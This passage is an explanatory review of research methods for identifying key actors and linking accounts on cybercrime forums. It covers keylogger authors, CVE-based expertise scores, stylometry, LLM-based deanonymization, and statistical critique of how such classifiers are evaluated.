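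Nearly all the most central people in this network were buyers or other participants. A seller usually stays in their own thread, while an active buyer visits many. Jeannot and colleagues therefore describe centrality as a measure of "market mobility" rather than "market power". But on Evolution, sellers had higher centrality than other users on average. The difference may partly come from how the networks were drawn. In the Evolution network, arrows point from everyone who replies to a thread to the person who started it, which gives sellers an advantage they don't have in a network of shared threads. The Evolution design is therefore better suited to finding sellers.

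### Telling developers from resellers

Sales and reviews can't identify developers, because a reseller may have more customers than the person who wrote the program. In *Using social network analysis to identify key hackers for keylogging tools*, Samtani and Chen (2016) narrowed the search to people on a large English-language forum who create and spread keyloggers, programs that secretly record what someone types. Many of the key people they found were among the forum's longest-standing members.

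Long-standing members may have more experience, but they have also had more time to gather connections, which the study measured. Comparing keylogger authors with other members who joined in the same year would help separate these explanations. The study's target also combines creating a tool with spreading it, so ranking high in its results isn't evidence that a member wrote one.

Other researchers start from the tools. Samtani, Chinn and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Emerging Hacker Assets and Key Hackers for Proactive Cyber Threat Intelligence*, collected malicious tools directly from large international forums and found many free crypters, keyloggers and programs for attacking websites and databases. Grisham, in a master's paper, used a neural network to detect mobile malware among forum attachments and then looked for the key authors associated with it. Starting from tools avoids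 some of the trouble with advertisements, because researchers have a file to examine. But the person who attached the file may have copied it from elsewhere, and free tools are especially easy to copy.

Having a program's source code is weak evidence that a seller developed it. On exploit.in, one seller offered a crypter by subscription and later sold the full source code for $2,000. Jeannot and colleagues describe a group of buyers who pay $1,500 to $20,000 for source code or a complete business package, sometimes to start a service of their own. After such a sale, both the seller and the buyer can advertise the program and truthfully say they have the code.

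Maintenance is better evidence of who develops a program. Antivirus companies keep learning to recognise crypters, so some sellers have to change part of the program every 24 to 48 hours. Someone who does this for months and can explain the changes either is a developer or has ready access to one. A reseller who bought an old copy will probably fall behind. An analyst could therefore look for dated updates, answers to technical questions and the earliest known copy of the code. None of the studies above reports testing these signs against a list of confirmed developers.

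Evidence from malware can also help. The settings file of one malware-delivery program contains the name of a crypter service sold on exploit.in, which is good evidence that criminals use the service. Price would have been a poor guide to the service's importance, since its cheapest option costs only $5 per file. The settings file doesn't show who wrote the crypter, because the service's operator may employ somebody else to write it.

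### Scoring technical experts

In *Identifying Key Expert Actors in Cybercrime Forums Based on Their Technical Expertise*, Ruellan, Labrèche and Paquet-Clouston tried to find experts across many forums at once. They used the skill-and-commitment scheme that criminologists developed for cannabis growers. Using a search engine run by the security company Flare, they collected 11,558 posts by 4,441 accounts on 124 forums, written between January 2015 and July 2023. Each post mentioned at least one CVE, the standard identifier for a publicly known software vulnerability, such as CVE-2019-12255.

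The team linked each vulnerability to the general type of weakness behind it, and then to attack patterns in MITRE's catalogue. This step removed 1,133 accounts whose vulnerabilities had no matching pattern. The team also dropped 57 patterns that more than 500 accounts had mentioned, because they were too common to distinguish anyone. That left 2,321 accounts and 263 patterns.

They then linked each account to its attack patterns and used the Leiden algorithm, a successor to Louvain, to find groups in the network. It found eight, ranging from 80 to 525 accounts. Seven had a recognisable theme, such as gaining more access to a system than permitted, scanning for weaknesses, or staying on a computer after it restarts, and the eighth was mixed. The groups are plausible, but they are based on shared subjects, so their members may never have spoken to each other.

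#### Three scores for one account

The team scored the 359 accounts that had at least four relevant posts. To illustrate the scoring, suppose Dogwood, the invented member who writes working attack code, mentions vulnerabilities in ten posts over 40 days, and these lead to ten attack patterns.

**Skill** is the 70th percentile of MITRE's ratings of how much skill each attack requires, with low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3. The 70th percentile is the value about seven-tenths of the way along the ordered list. If Dogwood's patterns include three low, three medium and four high, the list is 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, and the score is 3, while the average would be 2.1. The team chose this measure so that anyone with more than 30% high ratings would count as highly skilled.

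**Commitment** is the share of an account's posts that fit its group's interest. A post fits if at least half of its attack patterns belong to the group. If nine of Dogwood's ten posts fit, its commitment is 90%.

**Activity** is the number of posts divided by the number of days between the first and last post. For Dogwood, this is 10 / 40, or 0.25 posts a day.

The team used k-means to divide the 359 accounts into eight clusters and named the clusters according to the criminologists' scheme. The scores in the table are cluster averages.

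| Name given to the cluster | Accounts | Skill | Commitment | Posts per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 14 | 2.96 | 90% | 0.28 |
| Pro-amateurs | 86 | 2.96 | 25% | 0.12 |
| Pro-amateurs | 21 | 2.81 | 98% | 5.14 |
| Pro-amateurs | 5 | 2.38 | 18% | 10.67 |
| Average career criminals | 36 | 1.86 | 85% | 0.50 |
| Amateurs | 143 | 2.00 | 22% | 0.11 |
| Amateurs | 43 | 1.05 | 24% | 0.05 |
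| Amateurs | 11 | 1.95 | 25% | 4.14 |

Dogwood would almost certainly join the 14 professionals. That number is small partly because the team judged the 21 people in the third row to be pro-amateurs, as all their relevant posts came on a single day. They have high skill and even higher commitment, so under the original scheme they would be professionals too. Including them would raise the number of professionals to 35, and their share of the sample from 3.9% to 9.7%.

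The single day may also be misleading, because the study collected only posts that mention vulnerabilities. Someone could have discussed malware on a forum for years but mentioned vulnerabilities on only one day.

The paper describes the professionals as among the most senior members of their communities, but its figures don't support this. The professionals' relevant posts spanned an average of 159 days, compared with 449 days for the whole sample and 488 for the 86 pro-amateurs in the second row.

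#### Mentioning an attack and carrying it out

Pasting security bulletins can raise the other two scores as well as the skill score. If Birch, the invented guide writer, copied a news item about each of Dogwood's vulnerabilities into the forum on the same days Dogwood posted about them, all three scores would match Dogwood's. Birch's thousands of other posts wouldn't affect the scores, because they mention no vulnerabilities and so aren't in the data. Someone who asked ten times whether anyone had working attack code would also get the same scores.

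MITRE's rating can't separate these people because it describes the attack rather than the person using it. It may be a reasonable estimate of the skill needed to develop an attack from scratch, but once somebody publishes working code, others may be able to run it with little understanding. Vulnerabilities are also linked to attacks through broad types of weakness, so an account can receive a high rating for an attack that its owner never mentioned.

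The method can also miss experts. If Dogwood posted the same code without the identifiers, the search would find nothing, and even with identifiers, three posts would be too few. It would also miss someone who specialised in one of the 57 common attack patterns, however skilled they were.

Ruellan and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They call MITRE's skill rating a "black box" because its exact calculation isn't public. They estimated missing ratings from related patterns, and used the highest rating when a pattern had several. They knew this could exaggerate people's skill, but preferred that to missing someone dangerous. Their data contain no replies, and their cutoffs suit only this sample. They also warn that the pro-amateurs could include security analysts, forum administrators or undercover police.

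They defend the method by arguing that vulnerability identifiers filter out much of the idle talk and let a program search many forums quickly without relying on a reader's opinion. These are advantages. People who keep writing about difficult attacks are also probably more skilled on average than those who don't. But the scores measure interest in difficult attacks, and the study has no independent evidence of how closely that interest matches ability.

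Ruellan and colleagues suggest that future research examine everything written by the professionals and pro-amateurs, 126 in total. If they wrote as much as the sample average, they would have about 1,800 posts on vulnerabilities alone. At a minute each, one person could read those posts in about 30 hours and record who posted original code, who asked for help and who copied the news.

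## Linking several accounts to one person

The methods so far score accounts rather than people, so someone who sells through three accounts can look like three minor sellers, and a group that shares one account can look like a single busy member. **Account linking** means inferring that the same person runs two or more accounts. In tests, programs have done this well for people who write a lot, and large language models can now do it among tens of thousands of candidates. However, most of these tests used people who weren't trying to hide, so it is unclear how often a match on a cybercrime forum would be right.

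### Why people have several accounts

*Doppelgänger Finder* (Afroz, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, 2014) studied the leaked databases of four underground forums, all of which prohibited multiple accounts. Many members had them anyway, often because moderators had banned their first account. Some used a second account to fake demand and push up prices, or to keep risky goods such as drugs separate from their other business. Others built up an account's reputation and then sold the account, so the current owner of an account can have a reputation score that someone else earned.

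Suppose Cedar, the invented reseller with 800 completed sales, had spread them over three accounts called Cedar, Fir and Hazel.

| Account | Completed sales | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Maple | 500 | 1 |
| Oak | 420 | 2 |
| Pine | 350 | 3 |
| Cedar | 300 | 4 |
| Fir | 260 | 5 |
| Hazel | 240 | 6 |

An analyst with time to read only three histories would choose Maple, Oak and Pine, and miss the biggest seller on the forum. Splitting activity across accounts lowers other scores too. If this seller had started 30 threads with at least 30 replies each, a single account would have an h-index of 30, but three accounts with ten threads each would each have an h-index of 10. In the HackForums regression, that difference alone divides the odds of being a key actor by about 35.

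### Clues that connect accounts

Shared contact details are among the best clues, because sellers want customers to be able to reach them. After member data leaked from Maza, an exclusive Russian crime forum, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity noted that researchers can often connect accounts on different forums through their numbers on ICQ, an early messaging service. But ICQ numbers can change hands, and Afroz and colleagues found a forum member who wanted to buy new ones.

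Reused names are much weaker evidence. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) describes a search of underground forums for 836 aliases of convicted cybercriminals. Of these, 380 were identical to at least one forum username, but the researchers found a clear match for only 25 of those 380 (7%). Another 88 were inconclusive.

**Stylometry**, the statistical analysis of writing style, measures habits such as punctuation, short common words and sequences of letters. These habits vary with the setting. In *Blogs and Twitter Feeds*, a program that chose among 15 authors was right 93% of the time on blogs and 98% on Twitter. When the researchers trained it on blogs and tested it on Twitter, accuracy fell to 25%. An adapted version of Doppelgänger Finder raised this to about 89%.

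Posting times can add to the evidence from language, and *Digital Stylometry* (2016) combined the two to match profiles across social networks. Posting times alone would rarely be enough to link accounts on a large forum, where thousands of people may be online at the same hours.

Analysts can also compare embeddings of advertisements using **cosine similarity**, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

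$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The two invented advertisements for stolen logins in the first section, with embeddings (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), have a similarity of 0.99. The first advertisement and the question about graphics cards, whose embedding is (0.1, 0.9), have a similarity of only 0.22. The advertisements are similar because they sell the same thing, and nothing suggests that one person wrote both. Embeddings are therefore useful for linking accounts only if they also capture how people write.

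### Doppelgänger Finder

Afroz and colleagues compared every pair of accounts. For accounts A and B, their program estimates the probability that B wrote A's texts and the probability that A wrote B's, then multiplies the two to get a score. If either probability is close to zero, the score is too.

Earlier researchers had tested such methods by splitting one person's writing in half and treating the halves as two accounts. Afroz and colleagues used real separate accounts from the German-language forums Carders and L33tCrew. They selected 179 accounts with more than 4,500 words, including 28 pairs that shared an email address. The program found 23 of the 28 pairs and made four false matches, for a precision of 85% and a recall of 82%. This is a good result given the 15,931 possible pairs. But the people behind the 28 pairs had used the same email address on both forums, so they may not have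 been trying to hide that the accounts were theirs.

The team then searched for unknown pairs among 221 Carders members and checked the 21 highest-scoring pairs by hand. They judged ten to be true, three probably true, two unclear and six false or probably false. Precision was therefore 48%, or 62% if the probably true pairs are counted. The ranking was more informative, because the 12 highest-scoring pairs were all true or probably true. The number of pairs the program missed is unknown.

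The false matches included two members who had traded with each other, and two business partners who seem to have shared their accounts. Investigators might want to know about the partnership, but it would be wrong to treat the partners as one person. The Carders forum had its own detector for multiple accounts, which used browser cookies and had sorted 1,692 members into 400 groups, one of which contained 466 accounts. Afroz and colleagues suspect that shared computers and internet connections caused some of these links.

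The 221 members were less than 3% of those registered on Carders, because the others hadn't written enough private messages. Like centrality, this method leaves out quiet experts such as Dogwood.

### Searching many forums at once

Comparing every pair of accounts produces many more false matches as the number of accounts grows. Doppelgänger Finder wrongly matched about one in 4,000 unrelated pairs in its first test. With 1.1 million accounts, which form about 605 billion pairs, the same error rate would produce around 150 million false matches.

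In *A Methodology For Large-Scale Identification of Related Accounts in Underground Forums* (2021), Cabrero-Holgueras and Pastrana worked with a dataset of that size, covering 15 forums. They looked for distinctive content and personal information that people had left in their posts. Their method needs no labelled pairs, a major advantage because confirmed pairs are so rare. It identifies "related" accounts that probably belong to the same person or group. This claim is more cautious than saying that one person runs them, and it would also have been correct for the business partners on Carders.

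In *SYSML*, Maneriker, He and Parthasarathy (2021) combined writing style with data on how people interact. They tested their system on four dark-web forums, where members often move elsewhere when a forum closes. The right account appeared among the first ten results up to twice as often as with earlier methods. An analyst can check ten results by hand, so this is useful even when the first result is wrong.

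### Matching advertisements on dark-web markets

In the doctoral thesis *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning*, Saxena (2026) applied language models to sellers' advertisements. The largest dataset has 272,696 advertisements from the Alphabay, Dreams and Silk Road markets, posted under 3,896 seller names between 2012 and 2018. Saxena trained a BERT model to predict the seller from an advertisement's title and description. The model reached an F1 score of 0.90, averaged over sellers.

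That result is impressive given the thousands of possible answers, but the model had already seen other advertisements from the same sellers. The labels are also less reliable than they look, because Saxena treated identical names on different markets as the same seller. The search for convicted criminals' aliases shows how risky that assumption is.

Saxena also tested the model on markets it hadn't seen in training. There, the correct answer for a new seller was "others".

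| New markets | Advertisements | Sellers | F1 over all advertisements | F1 averaged over sellers | Average over sellers after training on the new markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valhalla and Berlusconi | 3,612 | 194 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Traderoute and Agora | 129,586 | 3,799 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.87 |

The first F1 score overstates performance because a model can do well by answering "others" most of the time. The second understates it because many of the sellers in the model's training data never appear on the new markets, and Saxena considers this score unreliable here. Neither score measures how often the model recognises a familiar seller who has moved, which is what an investigator would most want to know. The last column comes from BERT models trained from scratch on labelled advertisements from the new markets, so it is little evidence of how well a model can recognise sellers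 without new labels.

#### Aliases and copycats

To find sellers who use several names, Saxena compared the average cosine similarity between two sellers' advertisements with the similarity within each seller's own:

$$\text{normalised similarity} = \frac{2 \times \text{sim}(A,B)}{\text{sim}(A,A) + \text{sim}(B,B)}$$

If seller A's advertisements have an average similarity of 0.7 to each other, seller B's have 0.5, and the average similarity between A's and B's advertisements is 0.54, the adjusted similarity is 0.90. Without this adjustment, people who sell many kinds of goods would rarely match anyone, because even their own advertisements differ so much.

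With a threshold of 0.8, Saxena found 71 potential aliases in the largest dataset. These have no ground truth, so their precision is unknown.

Similar names did not reliably indicate similar advertisements. Among pairs of sellers with similar names, only 24% had an advertisement similarity of at least 0.7, and scores ranged from −0.26 to 0.98. Saxena suggests that the low-scoring pairs include copycats, who imitate another seller's name. Some sellers with unrelated names had very similar advertisements.

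This is plausible, but a low score could also come from one person whose writing had changed. Saxena also found sellers whose style changed so much between markets that the original model failed to recognise them. High scores are ambiguous too, because a copycat may copy the advertisements along with the name. Saxena advises investigators to treat the matches as starting points for manual work and strongly discourages using them as evidence.

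Another part of the thesis uses 87,595 escort advertisements from 41 US cities and derives 5,244 seller labels from phone numbers. A phone number is probably better evidence than a username, but several people can share one. The labels also don't show whether anyone was trafficked, and Saxena says the research doesn't directly identify trafficking cases.

### Matching accounts with large language models

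*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links accounts mainly through what people reveal about themselves, such as their work, location and interests. It summarises each account and uses embeddings to find similar ones. A language model then picks the most likely match or none, and the system ranks the matches by confidence. The researchers didn't test it on cybercrime forums.

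In one experiment, researchers matched 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology discussion site. These people had linked to LinkedIn from their Hacker News profiles, so the true matches were known. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers before the test. The table shows recall at 90% precision, first with a language model choosing among the most similar accounts and then with embeddings alone.

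| Candidate accounts | Language model | Embeddings alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 80% |
| 100 | 82% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 40% |
| 89,000 | 55% | 27% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45% | 12% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27% | 0% |

With the language model, recall falls by only about nine percentage points each time the number of candidates grows tenfold. If this trend held, recall would be about 46% for a forum with about 716,000 members, like HackForums. The result for stricter matching is less clear because the paper gives two figures for recall at 99% precision with 89,000 candidates, 45% in one place and 33% in another.

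Another experiment is closer to finding someone who returns to a forum under a new name. The team split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into two parts, with a one-year gap between them, and searched for each user's later part among 10,000 candidates. They found a third of the users at 99% precision. But unlike someone returning after a ban, these users had no reason to behave differently after the gap.

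Two accounts are much easier to match when they have more in common. In a test that used only the films people discussed in different Reddit communities, recall at 90% precision was 3% when the two accounts had one film in common and 48% when they had ten or more. Forum accounts that post only short advertisements may therefore be much harder to match than these experiments suggest.

#### When most accounts have no match

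In all these experiments, every account had a true match among the candidates. On a real forum, many people have only one account, and the system should return no match for them. Lermen and colleagues calculated how this affects precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi (T + M) + (1-\pi) F}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of accounts that have a match. Of those accounts, the system matches a share *T* correctly and a share *M* to the wrong account. *F* is the share of accounts without a match for which the system returns one anyway.

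The team reports a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 has a match. That would require a false-match rate, *F*, of about one in a million, but they tested only about 5,000 accounts without a match. Even if the system made no false matches among those 5,000, the true rate could be as high as six in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. Precision would then be about 1.5%. If one account in ten has a match, the same error rate still gives a precision of about 85%. The method looks promising where multiple accounts are common, but the claim about very rare matches needs a far larger test.

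Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may overestimate recall, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for other internet users. That may not hold on cybercrime forums, where people copy each other's advertisements and share or sell accounts.

### Linking two pseudonyms and naming a person

A link between two forum accounts doesn't reveal who owns them. A criminologist can follow someone's career across forums with only the link, but police also need a name to arrest that person.

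A wrong link between two pseudonyms merges two people's histories, so a minor buyer could inherit a malware seller's record and rise to the top of a watch list. A missed link splits one person's history, as in the example of Cedar, Fir and Hazel, and can make an experienced offender look like a newcomer. Analysts can usually correct both errors if they keep the original accounts separate and record the evidence for each link.

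Attaching the wrong name can do far more harm than missing the right one. A miss may leave an offender free to continue hurting people, but a wrong name may expose an innocent person to publicity, harassment or a police investigation. Lermen and colleagues also gave descriptions of 338 Hacker News users, with direct identifiers removed, to a language model that could search the web. It correctly named 226 of them and gave the wrong name for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. That is a precision of 90%, but in a criminal investigation each error would be a false lead about a real person. Even a correct match may not give police enough to act on. The low price also makes the method attractive to stalkers and criminals.

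Wrong links between accounts can also lead an analyst to name the wrong person. Suppose the analyst connects four accounts in a chain of three links, each with a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three links are right is 73%. If the fourth account carries someone's real name, a wrong link could get that person blamed for everything the first account did.

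## Testing whether the flagged accounts are the right ones

A classifier can do well in a published test and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags on a real forum, because key actors are far rarer on forums than in the datasets researchers use for testing. For example, about 78% of the accounts that EUREKHA's language model flagged in its test were key hackers, but the figure could be below 4% across the forum sections the team studied. Researchers have tried several better tests, though mostly on posts or sellers.

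### Accuracy and F1 in EUREKHA's test

Amadou and colleagues labelled 794 of 5,500 accounts, or 14.4%, as key hackers. A program that flagged nobody would therefore be 85.6% accurate. One of the graph neural networks they tried, which used BERT without fine-tuning, had an accuracy of 86.45% but an F1 score of 38.68%. Another was 84.81% accurate, slightly less than a program that flagged nobody.

The paper doesn't give the numbers of right and wrong answers, but accuracy and F1 together nearly determine them. F1 can also be written as

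$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}$$

The team kept 20% of the accounts, or 1,100, for testing. If key hackers were as common there as in the whole dataset, the test set had about 159 of them. The first network's accuracy of 86.45% means it misclassified 149 accounts, and its F1 score of 38.68% then implies that it correctly flagged 47 key hackers. It therefore missed about 112 key hackers and wrongly flagged about 37 other accounts. A program that flagged nobody would have classified only about ten fewer accounts correctly.

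Fine-tuned BERT did much better, with an accuracy of 95.09% and an F1 of 84.39%. The same calculation gives this table.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Key hackers** | 146 | 13 | 159 |
| **Others** | 41 | 900 | 941 |
| **Total** | 187 | 913 | 1,100 |

Assuming the test set contained 159 key hackers, BERT's precision is 78% and its recall is 92%. The 146 hits and 54 errors reproduce both published scores exactly, but the split between misses and false alarms depends on that assumption. The full EUREKHA system's scores imply 165 hits, so at least one of the test sets must have contained more than 159 key hackers. If BERT's contained 175, its errors would be 29 misses and 25 false alarms.

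The scores also need confirming. For each of the four language models, the paper lists the same accuracy and F1 on the training accounts as on the test accounts, presumably because of a copying error.

### From the test set to the whole forum

Amadou and colleagues drew their accounts from the hacking and market sections of HackForums, which have 465,385 users. What matters for an analyst is how many false alarms the model would raise among all of them. If *r* is recall, *f* is the share of other accounts that the model wrongly flags, and $\pi$ is the base rate, then

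$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

For BERT, *r* is 146/159, or 92%, and *f* is 41/941, or 4.4%. The first row below assumes that the 794 labelled key hackers are the only key hackers in these sections, and that the model makes errors at the same rates among unlabelled accounts. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
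| 794 key hackers, same error rates | 730 | 20,200 | 3.5% |
| Five times as many key hackers (3,970) | 3,650 | 20,100 | 15% |
| 175 key hackers in the test set instead of 159 | 660 | 12,600 | 5% |
| A false-alarm rate ten times lower | 730 | 2,000 | 26% |

Both assumptions in the first row are doubtful. There are almost certainly more than 794 key hackers, since the team labelled only about 1% of the users. The false-alarm rate is probably lower among the unlabelled users, because the average user in these sections has written only 27 posts and should be easy to reject. The paper doesn't explain how the team chose the 5,500 accounts, so it's hard to say how much lower. If they were a random sample, there would be about 67,000 key hackers and precision would stay at 78%, but key hackers would then be common enough to find without a program.

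The first row would produce a list of about 21,000 accounts. The team took two months to review 1,600 candidates by hand, so at that pace reviewing the list would take more than two years.

There were 794 key hackers, so for at least half of the flags to be right, the model could wrongly flag no more than about one in 640 other accounts. The test set was too small to show an error rate that low. Even if BERT had wrongly flagged none of the 941 other accounts in the test set, its true error rate on such accounts could still have been as high as one in 314, at the 95% confidence level.

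A change in the base rate can also change which model is best. RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, had a lower F1 of 82.54%. Its scores imply that it found 130 of the 159 key hackers and raised 26 false alarms. Across the two forum sections, it would find about 80 fewer key hackers than BERT but raise about 7,400 fewer false alarms. Most analysts would prefer RoBERTa despite its lower F1.

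The regressions from the earlier studies show the same thing more clearly. The HackForums regression found only 12 of 108 known key actors, so its F1 was at most 0.20, but at least half of the accounts it flagged were known key actors. Hughes and colleagues report that their regression found 31% of the 84 key actors on the gaming forum, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. It therefore flagged 26 key actors and between 5 and 12 other accounts, a precision of roughly 70% to 85%. These figures are probably too optimistic, because neither team tested its regression on new accounts. Still, an analyst who wants a few good leads may be better off with a model that flags few accounts, even if it misses most key actors.

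### Judging a ranked list

Most classifiers give each account a score and flag those above a cutoff. An analyst with time to read 50 accounts would start with the highest scores, so the most useful measure is **precision at 50**, the share of the 50 highest-scoring accounts that are key actors.

Suppose classifiers A and B each flag 21,000 accounts, 730 of them correctly, so their precision, recall and F1 are identical. A ranks 40 key actors in its top 50, while B spreads them evenly through its list and has about two in its top 50, so only A is useful.

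*Under the Underground* used AUC for private messages, which does take ranking into account but doesn't depend on the base rate. A yes-or-no classifier with BERT's error rates has an AUC of 0.94 whether key hackers make up 14% of accounts or 0.17%. A classifier with a high AUC can therefore produce a list that is almost entirely false alarms.

Precision at 50 also takes little work to measure, since reviewers need to read only 50 accounts. If 40 of them are key actors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%, which is narrow enough for most decisions.

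Amadou and colleagues report only accuracy and F1. The closest result for key actors comes from Pastrana and colleagues, whose best cluster of 223 accounts included 22 known key actors. The true number may be higher, because nobody had labelled the other accounts. For sellers, eight of the 40 people on Boekhout and colleagues' short lists were among the top fifth by future sales.

These results would mean more next to a simple list, such as the 50 accounts with the most posts on hacking boards.

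### Later years

The EUREKHA data run from September 2007 to June 2023. Amadou and colleagues shuffled the accounts before dividing them into training and test sets, so the model could learn from accounts that were active at the same time as those in the test set, or later, even though an analyst has only past data.

A fairer test would be to train the model on posts from before a set date, such as January 2019, and check which accounts became key actors afterwards. Reputation scores and post counts would also have to exclude activity after that date, because a reputation of 900 may result from the success the model is supposed to predict.

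One reason to expect worse results over time is that forum vocabulary changes. Pastrana and colleagues extracted the typical words of their 113 key actors and found that 28 of the actors used "lr", short for Liberty Reserve, a digital currency provider that shut down in 2013. A program could learn to look for this term, but it would be little help in finding key actors today.

Of these studies, Boekhout and colleagues' work on Evolution comes closest to a proper test over time, but seven of the eight future top sellers on its short lists were already top sellers. A test for key actors should count only those who weren't yet prominent on the chosen date.

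Hassane Amadou and colleagues ran HADES separately on each year from 2017 to 2019, but had no labels to check the results against. They found that two similar language models, BERT and All-MiniLM-L6, produced groupings of HackForums users that matched less closely as the years passed. They attribute this to changes in the forum's members and content. If so, a model chosen for its results in one year may not be the best choice two years later.

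### Other forums and other languages

Most of the evidence suggests that a classifier trained on one forum works less well on another. Di Tizio and colleagues cite work by Portnoff and colleagues, who trained and tested classifiers on eight forums to recognise the type of post, the product and the price. The classifiers performed significantly worse when used on a different forum. The model in *Under the Underground* that predicted private messages also did worse on a second forum, even though both forums were in German and dealt in stolen payment cards.

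Cuevas and Christin's model of sellers' revenue did better on markets outside its training data, probably because a sale means much the same on every market, while slang and reputation scores differ from one forum to the next.

Hughes and colleagues labelled new key actors on the gaming forum and trained new models, so they show only that the method can be reused on another forum, not that a trained model can. A company that wants to monitor a new forum would need to repeat the labelling and training. It should therefore ask whether a product's results come from a model trained on labels from the same forum.

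Language is an even bigger obstacle. On the closed Russian-English forum that Mischinger and colleagues studied, 80% of the 821,263 paragraphs were in Russian, and at most 30% of the forum's authors wrote in both languages. The team found 306 groups of paragraphs on subjects that came up only in Russian and 127 on subjects that came up only in English. Some of these groups were mainly lists of things such as series or bands.

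One of the Russian subjects was bypassing the password that protects a computer's start-up settings. The only related conversation in English was a request for help. An English-only classifier would therefore identify the person asking but miss the people who know the answer. HADES would have this problem because it deletes non-Latin characters.

Machine translation may help with Russian-language forums. Mischinger and colleagues compared four embedding models by the number of groups each found, the number of paragraphs it left out and its consistency between runs. They got the best results by translating the Russian text into English and using a general English model, which found an average of 2,300 groups, compared with 816 for a Russian model on the original text. But it also left out an average of about 451,000 paragraphs, or 55%, because they didn't fit into any group. None of the three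 criteria measures whether translation preserves the signs of expertise that a key-actor classifier needs. Bilingual reviewers could test this by labelling accounts from the original Russian posts and comparing their labels with the classifier's results on the translations.

### Removing the clues behind the labels

Researchers can check how much a score depends on circular labels by removing the measures and words they used to choose candidates, retraining the model and seeing how far the score falls.

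Amadou and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close. They compared four ways of describing a forum account in text, all of which included its reputation and number of posts.

| Threads | Replies | Best F1 with BERT |
|---|---|---|
| In full | Topic summary | 84.39% |
| In full | In full | 74.78% |
| Topic summary | Topic summary | 72.45% |
| Topic summary | In full | 67.89% |

When replies were summarised, replacing the full threads with topic summaries lowered F1 by 12 percentage points, so the model must rely heavily on the wording of threads. That could be because sellers describe their goods in them. But the team had also used words such as "botnet" to find candidates, so the model could be picking up those same words. Hiding them and the profile numbers would help separate the two explanations.

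The best score in this experiment, 84.39%, is identical to BERT's final test score, so the team seems to have used the test accounts to choose among 16 combinations of text format and shortening method. The highest of 16 scores is likely to be partly luck. The best combination led by more than seven points, so it was probably the right choice. But the team also tried 16 pairs of language model and graph neural network, and the two pairs it highlights had F1 scores of 0.870 and 0.867, close enough that a new set of accounts could easily reverse their order.

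### Blind review and later arrests

In a blind review, experts read flagged and unflagged accounts without knowing which are which. A small version could mix a classifier's top 50 accounts with the 50 that post most on hacking boards and 50 random active members. Two experts would read all 150 with the scores hidden. This would show whether the classifier identifies key actors better than a simple post count does, and how often the experts call an ordinary member a key actor.

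The manual check by Pastrana and colleagues was not blind. Neither they nor Hughes and colleagues included ordinary members for comparison, so it is unclear how many ordinary members would also have passed.

Later arrests provide evidence that doesn't depend on the researchers' judgement. Pastrana and colleagues used arrests and prosecutions to build their list of key actors, so they can't also use those cases to test it. But they could compare the 80 accounts they flagged in 2018 with court cases since then. Because the list is private, only they or people they trust could do this.

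Arrests are too rare to measure precision well. If police publicly identify 5% of a forum's key actors within five years, a list of 100 accounts with 90 real key actors would include an average of 4.5 identified people, and a list with 50 would include 2.5. Chance could easily hide that difference. It is more informative to take everyone police later arrested and count how many the program had ranked highly. The program's owners must also keep the list from the police until the test is over, or the list could cause some of the arrests.

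Matching arrested people to accounts adds more errors. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* used arrests to judge how important whole forums were. Its cases came from a volunteer-run website, now offline, that did not guarantee its records were complete or correct. The study also had to assume that its list of aliases was accurate and that people used the same alias on every forum.

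### How the sample affects the result

Two classifiers with nearly the same test scores can disagree on many of the posts they flag. Di Tizio and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,500 HackForums posts, then replaced 34 of those posts and trained it again. On a test of 500 posts, the two versions had precisions of 0.61 and 0.62 and recalls of 0.44 and 0.43. The team then ran both on about 11 million posts. The two versions agreed on only 67% of the posts that at least one of them put in the category for breaking into systems, and on 71% to 77% in the other three crime categories. Another type of classifier was more stable, with agreement between about 79% and 85%.

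This study classified posts, so its figures may not apply to accounts. But researchers can easily run the equivalent test by training a model several times on slightly different samples and comparing the top 100 accounts from each run. If only 60 accounts appear every time, the other 40 places on each list depend largely on chance.

Rare categories are also hard to test. In Di Tizio and colleagues' original sample of 1,500 posts, 59 were about knocking servers offline and 46 were about spam. The classifier put no posts in these categories in 53% of the test runs, and the team left both out of its comparison. Key actors are much rarer than that in a random sample of accounts, so a test can fail because it contains too few of them. For example, Hughes and colleagues set aside 16% of members to compare their models. That share would contain about 13 of the 84 key actors, so missing one more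 would lower recall by nearly eight percentage points.

Researchers can avoid this problem by checking more of the accounts likely to belong to key actors, then correcting for the uneven sample. Suppose a program ranks 100,000 accounts, and reviewers check them as follows.

| Part of the ranking | Accounts | Read | Key actors found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 70 |
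| Next 2,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 10 | 100 |
| The rest | 97,900 | 500 | 0 | 0 to 590 |

Precision at 100 is 70%. Recall is much less certain. If the bottom group contains no key actors, the top 100 include 70 of the 170 key actors, a recall of 41%. But finding none among 500 accounts is still consistent with a rate of 0.6%, which would mean about 590 more key actors and a recall of 9%. Showing high recall on a whole forum therefore requires a large random sample of the accounts that the program rejected.

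### Errors that follow a pattern

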